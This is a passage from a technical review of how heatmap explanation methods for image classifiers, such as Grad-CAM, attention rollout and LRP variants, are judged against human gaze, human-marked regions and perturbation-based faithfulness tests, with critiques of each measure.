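| Average drop in confidence (lower is better) | 0.045 | 0.108 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.134 | 0.067 |
| Average gain in confidence (higher is better) | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.107 | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| Share of images with a gain (higher is better) | 0.465 | 0.416 | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.274 | 0.724 |

The gaze and faithfulness rankings only partly agree. On the buildings, Grad-CAM came last on most scores of both kinds, but rollout led on gaze and AttnLRP led on three of the five faithfulness scores. In a further removal test, AttnLRP did best of the three methods on the buildings, the scenes and a third set of 5,000 photographs.

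AttnLRP's poor insertion score on the buildings needs checking before anyone relies on it. The scores' standard deviation was 0.445, almost the largest possible for scores between zero and one with that average. Many images must therefore have scored near zero and many others near one, which may point to a technical fault.

The paper's purpose was to introduce RFEM, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, as rollout does, but keeps the heads separate and discards all but the unusually high values. Its peak height on the building images was 1.01, compared with 0.79 for rollout. A version that also uses gradients, which make it class-specific, reached 1.13 and had the best result on all four gaze scores. The researchers tested different cut-offs on the same images, so some of RFEM's lead may come from tuning.

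The researchers argue that matching human attention should take precedence over other criteria, because heatmaps are meant for people. But gaze records contain no information about the classifier, so they can't show whether a heatmap is faithful to it. The gaze comparison also lacks a simple baseline. In the removal test, the researchers used a blob at the centre of every image as a baseline, since photographers tend to put the subject there. People tend to look there too, but the paper doesn't report how well the blob matched their gaze.

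### Gaze and three kinds of network

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared human gaze with heatmaps from a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer and Vision Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, which processes image patches in sequence and carries information in an internal state instead of using attention. The images showed birds, chest X-rays and faces with different expressions.

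Each kind of network had its own attribution methods. ResNet-50 had Grad-CAM and two related methods, including Score-CAM, which weights the feature maps by masking the image instead of using gradients. The transformer had Chefer and colleagues' hybrid of relevance and gradients, which Stefani and colleagues call ViTLRP. Mamba had its own version of LRP. The table shows results on test images. Jensen-Shannon similarity, like the similarity score above, is one for identical maps and zero for maps that don't overlap.

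| Network and method | Correlation, birds | Correlation, faces | Correlation, X-rays | Jensen-Shannon similarity, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Transformer, hybrid | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Transformer with most weights frozen, hybrid | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.65 |
| Mamba, LRP | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.82 |

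Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 matched gaze better than the hybrid on the transformer for birds and faces. Because both the method and the network differed, this is not evidence that Grad-CAM matches people better than LRP, or that convolutional networks see more as people do. Grad-CAM's grid in this study had 14 by 14 cells and the hybrid's 28 by 28, so Grad-CAM would have drawn coarser maps even if both networks had used the same evidence. This may partly explain why Stefani and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have a broader focus than transformers.

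Other rows show how much a single factor can change the correlation. Replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM on the same ResNet-50 raised the X-ray correlation from 0.15 to 0.35. With the same heatmap method, freezing most of the transformer's weights during training lowered the correlation on faces from 0.46 to 0.28.

The X-ray scores also conflict. Mamba's maps had the highest similarity to the radiologist's gaze, 0.82, but no correlation with it. Stefani and colleagues infer that the maps highlighted the right region with the wrong intensities inside it, but this is very unlikely. If Mamba's maps and the gaze maps had been bright in the same limited region and dark elsewhere, their correlation over the whole image would have been clearly positive, even with unrelated intensities inside the region. More likely, both were spread over much of the image, like the nearly flat map in the dog example.

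They report that the frozen transformer gave better explanations of X-rays, although its accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. This finding has the same problem, because the similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.65 but the correlation fell from 0.16 to slightly below zero.

### Regions that people marked

Researchers in this area have used outlines for longer than gaze. For *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) built a benchmark by having ten online workers per image draw around the areas that best represented an object, such as a cat. Adding up their marks gives a graded mask, with higher values where more people agreed. People often marked an animal's face, whereas an ordinary outline of the object gives every part equal weight.

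Others have since used these masks to compare classifiers as well as methods. Morrison, Mehra and Perer, in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, tested Grad-CAM and XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image using gradients, on the same four networks and 100 images. This design separates the two factors that Stefani and colleagues changed together. The average overlap with the masks was:

| Network | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
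|---|---|---|
| Swin (transformer) | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 (convolutional) | 0.189 | 0.221 |

Grad-CAM had both the best result, on Swin, and one of the worst, on CaiT. Its average over all four networks was higher than XRAI's, but XRAI did better on EfficientNet. Whether Grad-CAM matches human attention better than XRAI therefore depends on the network.

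#### Radiologists' outlines

The best-known comparison in medicine is a 2022 Stanford study of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. The researchers tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM and LRP, on a convolutional network. Grad-CAM generally matched the first pair's outlines best, but its overlap with them was on average 24% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% lower.

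The gap was widest for small or irregular findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% below that of the radiologists, which is consistent with its coarse grid. The classifier detected pacemakers, tubes and other devices very well, but Grad-CAM's highest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. On two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), Grad-CAM overlapped more with the first pair's outlines than the second group did. Experts evidently disagree about some boundaries, so a perfect overlap score would mean little in those cases.

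LRP ranked lower, but its overlap score is for smoothed maps, which differ from the ones people usually see. LRP's fine-grained maps have gaps between bright pixels, so the researchers blurred them with a filter 80 pixels wide before measuring overlap. They tuned this width on separate images.

Medical researchers continued to use such scores. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines of tumours, with hits in 91% of cases. These figures can't show that Grad-CAM has improved since the Stanford study, because the scans, findings and classifier differ between the two studies.

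Other recent papers use looser standards. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (2026) measures how much of a Grad-CAM map falls within the lungs, using masks drawn by software, so a map that highlights the wrong lung can still score well. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and found at least partial agreement with the expected region in 95. But all 100 came from correct classifications, and the clinicians still saw attention to image artefacts in nine.

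### What a mismatch can mean

A low score can result from a flaw in the heatmap or in the classifier. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes some COVID-19 classifiers that relied on side markers, annotations and borders in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease in the lungs. A faithful heatmap of such a classifier would score low against a radiologist's outline.

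We can use the score to judge the classifier only if we already trust the heatmap, and the reverse. Mohseni and colleagues explicitly assumed that the maps were faithful, so a low score counts against the classifier. Researchers who rank attribution methods by the same score instead assume that the classifier relies on what people marked. The Stanford researchers assumed neither, and acknowledged that they could not tell whether the classifier or the method was at fault. They worried most that people would reject a sound classifier because of a bad map.

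Comparing several methods on one classifier doesn't resolve this. If all of them miss the marked region, the classifier may well be using something else, but the methods may also share a weakness, such as a coarse grid. If only one misses it, that method may be the only faithful one. The marks can also leave out what the classifier used. Mohseni and colleagues removed everything outside the animal from their masks to correct for imprecise drawing, so if a classifier relied on snow, correctly highlighting the snow could not improve a map's score.

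Finding out which is at fault requires testing the classifier directly, as the audit of mammogram heatmaps did by filling in the lesion.

### How gaze differs from preference

Gaze shows where people looked for information, which may not be the part of the image they based their decision on. A radiologist, for example, has to look over the whole lung before calling it normal. In the face images used by Stefani and colleagues, people looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while Grad-CAM highlighted the mouth and cheeks. The same people might well prefer the Grad-CAM map if asked to choose, because a smile is a good reason to call a face happy.

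The task also changes gaze. The people who saw the faces looked at each one for three seconds with no task, whereas the classifier had to distinguish seven emotions. The gaze on the birds came from 25 non-experts who compared two similar species and then had to identify one of them. The gaze on the X-rays came from a single radiologist. A classifier could match one of these gaze records and not the others because they were collected differently.

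Gaze is usually recorded once per image rather than once per class, so rollout isn't penalised for giving every class the same map. Colours and overlays can affect which heatmaps people choose, but they don't affect gaze scores. The way a method draws its maps still matters, because gaze maps are smooth and the scores probably favour blobs over fine outlines.

People decide what to mark, so marks are closer to opinions than gaze is. Mohseni and colleagues checked how close by having 200 online workers rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from one to ten. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with how well the maps matched the graded masks and at 0.27 with how well they matched plain outlines of the animals, so these matches account for only about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings.

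Some of the remaining variation followed a pattern. Like the participants in Zhao and colleagues' study, raters were more critical of maps that missed part of the animal than of maps that included background. They were also lenient when a photograph showed several animals and the map marked only one. No one rated any map below three, even those that matched the masks very poorly. Ratings tracked mask scores differently when the workers rated LIME's blocky maps of the same images, so people may not like two methods' maps equally even when their mask scores are equal.

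## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful to the classifier

Votes and gaze records contain no information about the classifier, so testing faithfulness requires changing something and checking whether the heatmap fits the result. The usual tests remove parts of the image, switch the class, or replace the network's weights with random ones. These tests don't require human opinion, but they depend on technical choices that can change which method scores best.

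### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test removes or restores regions in the order of their scores and tracks the classifier's output. In the most common version, deletion, the highest-scoring region goes first. Suppose a photograph of a dog divides into four patches, which show the head, the body, some grass and the sky. One heatmap ranks the patches in that order and another ranks them in reverse. The classifier's "dog" score falls as follows:

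| Ranking | Nothing removed | One patch | Two patches | Three patches | All four | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Sky, grass, body, head | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

The area under the curve is the sum of the averages of neighbouring scores, each multiplied by the share of the image removed between them, here a quarter. For the first map, it is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30. A lower area is better, because a faithful map should give the highest ranks to the patches that the score depends on most.

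Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring patches first, so a larger area is better. The second row of the table, read from right to left, gives the first map's insertion scores. The empty image scores 0.1, the head alone 0.3, the head and body 0.7, and so on, for an area of 0.575. A map's insertion area equals the deletion area of the reversed ranking if both tests use the same steps and filler. Deletion is most sensitive to the top of the ranking, while the insertion area shrinks when a map ranks something the classifier needs near the bottom.

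A deletion area of 0.30 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a classifier fails as soon as anything is missing, every map gets a low deletion area, including a useless one. Removing patches in random order provides a baseline by showing how much of the drop would occur regardless of the map.

The regions removed in the test also differ in shape across the three methods. Rollout ranks whole patches, whereas a pixel-level LRP map picks out scattered pixels, and removing these can disrupt a classifier as noise would, wherever they are. Converting every map to scores for the same patches, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* did for breast MRI, makes the comparison fairer.

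### What replaces the removed patches

A program that removes patches from an image has to fill them with something. Black squares, grey squares and random colours all produce pictures unlike anything in the training data. If the "dog" score falls, the patches may have contained evidence the classifier used, or the classifier may be responding badly to the fill.

The breast MRI study measured how much the filler matters. The researchers deleted patches in random order and in the order given by Grad-CAM, with four ways of removing them:

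| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below the scans' normal range | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White, far above it | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| The scan's own lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

Grad-CAM's maps are clearly better than chance when tested with attention masking, but with the extreme black filler, the same maps of the same scans seem to provide almost no information about the classifier. The black patches probably disrupted the classifier so much that their position hardly mattered.

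Attention masking blocks the chosen patches inside the transformer's attention step, so the other tokens receive no information from them. The researchers consider it the most principled option because it adds no filler that the classifier could misinterpret. But it can't be used to test a convolutional network, and an incomplete set of patches can still be unusual input for a transformer trained only on complete sets.

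A gentler filler has the opposite problem, because it may leave some of the evidence in place. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps on images of silicon wafers, where faulty chips appear as patterns of pixels. They filled the removed pixels first with zeros, the background value, and then with a blurred copy of the image. Rollout's deletion area on a small vision transformer rose from 0.221 to 0.693, which moved it from best to second worst among four pairings of a network with a method. Blurring a tight cluster of faulty chips leaves a smudge in the same place, which may be enough for the classifier to recognise the pattern.

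#### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) removed the highest-scoring pixels from all the images, then trained a new network on the altered images so that they would not be unfamiliar to it. They measured how far accuracy fell. Several attribution methods did about as badly as a random ranking.

However, the heatmaps explain the original classifier, not the new network. Suppose the original classifier recognises wolves by the snow, and a faithful method marks the snow. Once the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the animal instead and remain accurate, so the faithful method gets a poor score. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped hole still indicates a bird. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong,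 Leemann and colleagues (2022) reduced this leak by filling each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, and their method needs no retraining.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) points out that retraining also can't score an individual heatmap. Retraining may help someone choose a method for a whole dataset, but not decide whether to trust the heatmap of one patient's scan.

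### The class-swap test

In a class-swap test, the evaluator takes one image showing a dog and a cat and generates a heatmap for each class. If the classifier uses different evidence for the two animals, the maps should differ. Attention rollout always fails this test because it produces the same map for every class.

Combining the class swap with deletion makes the test stricter. Removing the top patches of the dog map should lower the "dog" score and leave the "cat" score about the same or raise it. Removing the top patches of the cat map should do the reverse. A method that produced different maps for the two classes would still fail if the maps didn't highlight the patches each score depends on.

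Chefer and colleagues ran deletion on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the correct class. LRP's deletion area was 41.94% for the predicted class and 41.93% for the correct class, while Grad-CAM's was 34.06% and 33.56%. LRP's result is consistent with the nearly identical LRP maps they found for images with two objects, but on its own it is weak evidence that LRP's maps barely depend on the class. The classifier is right about most photographs, so the predicted and correct classes are usually the same, and even a fully class-specific method's deletion area would change little.

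Heatmaps for two similar animals can overlap without either being wrong, because the animals share features. An image with a dog and a cat in different places is a better test of faithfulness.

### The randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the class scores and working back towards the image. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise each image's label.

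Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps still traced the object, much as an edge detector would, after the upper layers had lost everything they had learned. Someone who looked only at these maps would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the network.

Rollout was not in that study, but its map can change only once the randomisation reaches a layer that affects the attention weights.

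#### Why some LRP rules forget the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that several versions of LRP also ignore the later layers, and explained mathematically why. The problem arises with rules that share out only positive contributions, such as the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

Consider a network with two units in each layer. Every unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other one. An explanation of "dog" starts with all the relevance in the left unit, and an explanation of "cat" starts with all of it in the right unit:

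| Layers passed | "Dog" relevance (left, right) | "Cat" relevance (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

The difference shrinks to 40% of its previous size in each layer, so after five layers the two maps are almost identical. A real network's shares vary from layer to layer, but positive shares that add up to one cannot widen the difference. The difference can grow when some shares are negative. For example, if each unit passed 150% of its relevance to one unit and −50% to the other, the total would stay the same but the difference would double.

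The criticism therefore applies only to some LRP rules. The basic rule keeps negative contributions and need not converge in this way. Of the methods Sixt and colleagues analysed, only DeepLIFT took account of the later layers. The mathematics also helps explain Chefer and colleagues' result on two-object images, because their LRP baseline counted only positive contributions.

#### The reply

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They had noticed that methods that did well on the randomisation test often did badly on perturbation tests, and vice versa. They gave two reasons to distrust rankings based on the randomisation test.

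Testing a heatmap by randomising the network's weights and checking that the map changes completely has two problems. First, a program that colours pixels at random produces a completely different map every time, so it gets an excellent score without explaining anything. Second, when only the upper layers are randomised, the lower layers still respond strongly to the outline of a dog in a photo, and that signal is likely to influence the output whatever the weights above it are. A faithful map of the partly random network would then still highlight the dog, and so would score badly.

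Several of these researchers helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check their argument about noise. Even if that argument is right, the positive-only rules still lose class information because of their arithmetic. It is reasonable to use the randomisation test as a minimum requirement. A map that stays almost the same when every layer is random can't show what the network learned, but a larger change doesn't make one method more faithful than another. Nishankar and colleagues use the test this way in their HiLRP paper, to confirm that their maps depend on the learned weights.

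### How rollout and Grad-CAM score

Researchers rank heatmap methods for faithfulness mainly with perturbation tests. To compare the methods fairly, they have to apply every method to the same classifier, because a different network would give the methods something different to explain.

Chefer and colleagues published the comparison that later papers took as their starting point. They measured a standard vision transformer's accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images while removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. Rollout beat Grad-CAM and LRP in both removal orders. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, the area under its accuracy curve was 20.05% (lower is better). When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, its area was 53.1% (higher is better), against 43.49% for LRP and 41.52% for Grad-CAM. Chefer and colleagues' own hybrid of relevance and gradients narrowly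 beat rollout in both tests. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because newer LRP rules for transformers have replaced the LRP baseline.

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) object that standard deletion removes the least important pixels only after all the others have gone, which hides what those pixels contribute by themselves. Their measure, SaCo, sorts the pixels into groups by heatmap score, removes one group at a time from the otherwise complete image, and compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also causes the larger drop in confidence, the difference between the two scores counts in the map's favour. Otherwise, it counts against the map.

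Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing each one lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The first group has the highest score and causes the largest drop, so its score differences from the other two, 0.3 and 0.5, are added. The second group scores higher than the third but causes a smaller drop, so their difference, 0.2, is subtracted. Dividing the total of 0.6 by the largest possible total, 1.0, gives a SaCo of 0.6. A random map scores about zero on average, and a map with everything in the wrong order scores −1.

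In the following table, each row compares the methods on the same transformer or set of transformers:

| Study and measure | Better | Rollout | Grad-CAM | LRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues, deletion area | Lower | 20.05% | 34.06% | 41.94% | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues, SaCo with ten groups | Higher | 0.245 | 0.114 | 0.012 | About 0 |
| Jia and colleagues, deletion area | Lower | 0.221 | 0.492 | Not tested | 0.480 |
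| *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, deletion area | Lower | 0.413 | 0.336 | Not tested | 0.512 |
| Nishankar and colleagues, Faithfulness Estimate | Higher | −0.120 | 0.013 | −0.025 (AttnLRP) | Not reported |

Rollout does better than Grad-CAM in the first three rows and worse in the last two. Counting rows is a poor way to choose between them, because the studies used different versions of Grad-CAM, different images and different ways of removing evidence.

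#### Where rollout leads

The gap between rollout and Grad-CAM on the wafer images may come from the choice of layer. Jia and colleagues took Grad-CAM from the transformer's last encoder layer, where the gradient for the patch tokens can be exactly zero, and the Grad-CAM map in one of their examples is blank. A blank map ranks pixels arbitrarily, which would explain why Grad-CAM's deletion area of 0.492 is so close to that of a random order. Rollout's 0.221 still shows that its ranking contained information about this classifier.

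Rollout's ranking was also far from the best possible. RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records the effect on the output, reached a deletion score of 0.093 on the same network. The test somewhat favors RISE because both replace pixels with zeros, but the result still shows how much rollout missed.

Grad-CAM did little better on the convolutional networks in the audit, for which it was designed. Its deletion area was 0.486 on a ResNet, compared with 0.498 for a random order, and it was slightly worse than random on a DenseNet. The wafer images are only 64 pixels wide, and the maps mostly marked a whole quarter of the wafer, often the same quarter regardless of the defect. Maps this coarse had little chance of locating a scratch. The result is a reason for caution with small images, but it may not apply to photographs with a finer grid.

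In the two studies on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had usable gradients. Wu and colleagues followed Chefer and colleagues in applying it to the last attention layer, where it scored 0.114. That layer's attention weights alone, without gradients, scored 0.184, and combining the same weights with their gradients in a more detailed way raised the score to 0.378. The gradients evidently contained useful information, which Grad-CAM may have lost by averaging them into one number for each attention head.

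Adding information from all the layers also raised the score, from 0.184 to 0.245 (plain rollout) without gradients and from 0.378 to 0.456 with them. On this measure, a user of rollout would gain more from a related method that uses gradients than from switching to Grad-CAM.

#### Where Grad-CAM leads

In the breast MRI study, a transformer sorted 3D scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. Grad-CAM did better than rollout on deletion, where a lower area is better, with 0.336 against 0.413, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. Grad-CAM also did better on insertion, with 0.637 against 0.565. Both methods beat a random order on both tests.

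The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM did best because its maps are specific to one class. To test this, they averaged its maps over all three classes, using the absolute size of the gradients. The averaged maps had a deletion area of 0.475, much worse than rollout's. The averaging may have harmed the maps in other ways too, so the result doesn't prove that class information explains Grad-CAM's whole advantage. Class information is still a good reason to prefer Grad-CAM for someone who needs to know why the classifier chose "malignant", but it matters less to someone who wants to know which slices and patches the network used in general.

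The classifier was right about only 57% of the test scans. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a heatmap can be faithful to a poor classifier, but a more accurate classifier might use different evidence, which could change how the heatmap methods rank.

The details of Grad-CAM mattered here too. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies features and gradients position by position instead of averaging the gradients first, had a deletion area of 0.417 and was clearly worse than Grad-CAM. Averaging seems to have hurt Grad-CAM a great deal on ImageNet but helped it on the MRI scans, where the adapted method used different features, so no general rule about averaging fits both results.

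The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, dated August 2026, is the most recent comparison of rollout, Grad-CAM and AttnLRP. It covers eight networks, but only one of them, a standard vision transformer, works with all three methods. Its Faithfulness Estimate removes 448 pixels at a time and measures how strongly the heatmap's values for those pixels correlate with the drop in the classifier's output. Grad-CAM scored 0.013 and AttnLRP scored −0.025, both close to no correlation. Rollout scored −0.120, so the regions it rated highly tended to matter slightly less to the classifier than the others.

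The benchmark put AttnLRP at a disadvantage because the researchers first took the absolute value of every score. For example, a pixel with a score of −5 counts strongly against "dog", but after this step it looks like strong evidence for "dog", even though removing it would raise the "dog" score. Rollout and Grad-CAM have no negative scores, so this step did not change their heatmaps.

The precision of these averages is also unclear. The researchers report using 1,000 images, but their companion paper on HiLRP gives many of the same localisation scores for a sample of 100. Their significance tests left out rollout and AttnLRP because neither method runs on all eight networks. The result gives reason to doubt that rollout's lead in the older studies holds generally, but it is too weak to rank Grad-CAM first.

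#### The reversal on a second dataset

Jia and colleagues repeated their audit on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, some with defects. Rollout now had the worst deletion area of the four pairings, 0.770, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.413 and 0.671 on the other three networks. The audit has no Grad-CAM result for the transformer on these photographs, so the reversal they describe is not between methods on the same classifier. It also has no random order for comparison.

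The task may also have made the test unreliable. The classifiers had to decide only whether a product was good or defective, and all the test images showed defects. A photograph full of black holes could well look defective, so removing the real defect might not lower the "defective" score. Grad-CAM's insertion area of 0.944 on the DenseNet supports this, because an area that high is possible only if the classifier was already confident when most of the image was still black. If so, a high deletion area is weak evidence that a heatmap is unfaithful.

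Rollout's heatmaps also overlapped more with the outlines of the actual defects (0.244) than Grad-CAM's did on the other networks (at most 0.141). An engineer looking for a scratch might find rollout's heatmap the most helpful, even though rollout had the worst deletion score.

### How LRP scores

LRP has some of the worst and some of the best results, and much of the difference comes from which version is used. The baseline in Chefer and colleagues' comparison passed on only positive contributions and came last on deletion. In Wu and colleagues' study, LRP and the version that treats attention weights as constants (0.016) both scored close to zero, about as well as a random map would have done.

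Neither comparison included AttnLRP. In the Bordeaux study described in the previous section, it was the best of the three methods on a removal test with all three sets of images. Achtibat and colleagues found that the choice of rule can more than double such scores, so a low score for "LRP" may reflect an unsuitable rule.

SaCo may also work poorly for pixel-level maps. The top tenth of an LRP map's pixels can be scattered across the whole image, and so can the next tenth. Removing either group then leaves most of every object visible, so the difference between the resulting drops in the classifier's confidence may be mostly noise.

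Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP and Grad-CAM with a more demanding reference, the Shapley value. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's score when that region is added, taken over every order in which the regions can be added to an empty image. In the dog example, adding the head first raises the score by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3, while adding it last raises the score by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9. Insertion and deletion each follow only one order. Because the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of regions, the researchers sampled 64 orders for each of 50 images.

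| Network | HiLRP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.528 | 0.515 |
| PVT | 0.531 | 0.449 |
| EfficientViT | 0.417 | 0.077 |

These are rank correlations with the Shapley values, each with an uncertainty of about 0.06. Only the difference on EfficientViT is clear, and Grad-CAM was already known to break down there. On the other two networks, Grad-CAM and a good version of LRP agree with the Shapley values about equally well. The researchers developed HiLRP themselves. Shapley values depend on what fills the missing regions. Rollout can't run on any of the three networks.

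### When the measures disagree

If all these measures captured faithfulness, they would rank methods in roughly the same order. Wu and colleagues compared SaCo with four standard perturbation measures, image by image. The standard measures had an average rank correlation of 0.48 with one another, but only about 0.2 with SaCo. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that SaCo captures something the others miss. Its correlations could also be low because it is less accurate, so the correlations alone don't show which measure to trust.

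Their test with random maps is better evidence. A map of random noise contains no information about the classifier, so a sound measure should rank it at or near the bottom. The standard measures sometimes ranked noise above respected methods, including Chefer and colleagues' hybrid. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by the hybrid, by attention weights or at random. Once confidence is that low, the order of the remaining pixels can hardly affect the result.

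The ranking also depended on the order in which pixels were removed. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, ranked best on the three measures that remove the most important pixels first and worst on the one that starts with the least important. Reporting only one order could therefore have made it look like the best method or the worst.

SaCo can also fail when an image contains redundant evidence. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the classifier, removing one dog at a time barely changes the classifier's score, so SaCo would treat both as unimportant, whereas deletion would eventually remove both and record the drop in score.

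Some measures barely respond to the heatmap. The commonly used Faithfulness Correlation removes random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with higher total heatmap scores cause larger drops in the classifier's output. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, every average lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the eleven methods in the significance test were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.57). The default setting removes 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and blanking so few scattered pixels does not change most classifiers' answers. Larger sets might work better, but Nishankar and colleagues did not try them.

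Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 measures by applying them to nine real explanation methods and three dummy ones, such as random maps. Some measures correlated so closely that they were redundant. Changing the filler that replaces removed pixels had a large effect on the scores, and some measures did not rank the dummy methods below the real ones.

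#### Averages and single maps

A measure that ranks methods sensibly on average can still be a poor guide for a single image. Suppose LRP has the better deletion area on 60% of images and Grad-CAM on the other 40%. A test on 10,000 images would clearly show LRP ahead, but a doctor who chose LRP for one scan on that basis would still have a 40% chance of getting the less faithful map.

Tomsett and colleagues tested this kind of consistency with statistics that psychologists use to check whether examiners rank the same candidates alike. They treated each image as an examiner and each attribution method as a candidate. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. They used one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector, and replaced the removed pixels with either the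 dataset's average colour or random colours.

They found that the measures could be unreliable from image to image and sensitive to details such as the filler, and that different measures did not seem to capture the same property. One of the four methods, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, is equivalent to LRP's epsilon rule on their network, so these findings apply directly to at least one version of LRP. Their experiments used a single small network, but the later results on transformers give little reason to think the problem has gone away.

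### What the tests can still establish

The firmest conclusions come from the formulas, so they don't depend on a filler or a dataset. Rollout isn't class-specific, and LRP rules that pass on only positive contributions lose information about the class.

In perturbation tests, rollout's ranking was clearly better than chance on the wafer images and the MRI scans, so its maps can contain real information about what a transformer used. Grad-CAM was better than chance on the MRI scans but close to chance on the wafers, probably because of its coarse grid and the choice of layer. These results don't establish a general order of faithfulness for rollout, Grad-CAM and LRP, because the order depends on the network, the version of each method and how the test removes evidence.

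A comparison can still be informative for a particular classifier. It should include a random order, use at least two fillers (or attention masking if the network is a transformer), and remove patches in both directions. It should also report how often each method wins on individual images, along with the averages. If a map does no better than chance under all these conditions, there is good reason not to use it on that classifier. If one method wins under all of them, its lead is unlikely to come from the filler alone. If the winner changes with the filler, the test has not separated the methods, even if one has the better average.

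## Why people can prefer a wrong explanation

Perturbation tests can disagree about which heatmap is the most faithful, but asking people which one they find most convincing doesn't settle the question, because a classifier may not use the parts of a picture that people look at. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) comes close to letting people decide. It ranked heatmap methods for an AI detector by how well their maps matched regions that survey participants had marked in pictures, some of them made by AI. The study assumed that the papers introducing these methods had already established their faithfulness, but a method can do well on one network and no better than chance on another. Matching the marks doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful either. Participants concentrated on people in the pictures, especially their faces, which people look at out of habit, while an AI detector may use something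 quite different. The marks matched the heatmaps best when nobody was in the picture.

### What raters compare a map with

In a typical preference study, raters see an image, a label and one or more heatmaps, but not the computation behind the label. They can therefore check a heatmap only against the reasons they would give for the label themselves. A high rating means that the heatmap matches those reasons. The heatmap is then correct only if the classifier relies on the same things as the rater, and people usually look at a heatmap to find out whether it does.

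Raters can sometimes detect a flawed method by comparing its maps. If the maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical, they can see that the method isn't class-specific. After seeing fifty maps from one method, they might notice that it always outlines the most prominent object. But these comparisons expose only crude failures, because a map can change with the class and the image and still mark the wrong regions.

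Training the raters wouldn't solve the problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, nobody can supply the correct answers that such training would need. The exception is a classifier with a deliberate flaw, such as the one that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Researchers can compare the map with that known flaw without human ratings.

Raters' taste in outlines and colours further weakens preference as evidence that a map is faithful, but this matters less than how often classifiers rely on the same image features as people. If plausible maps were usually faithful too, preference would still be a reasonable guide.

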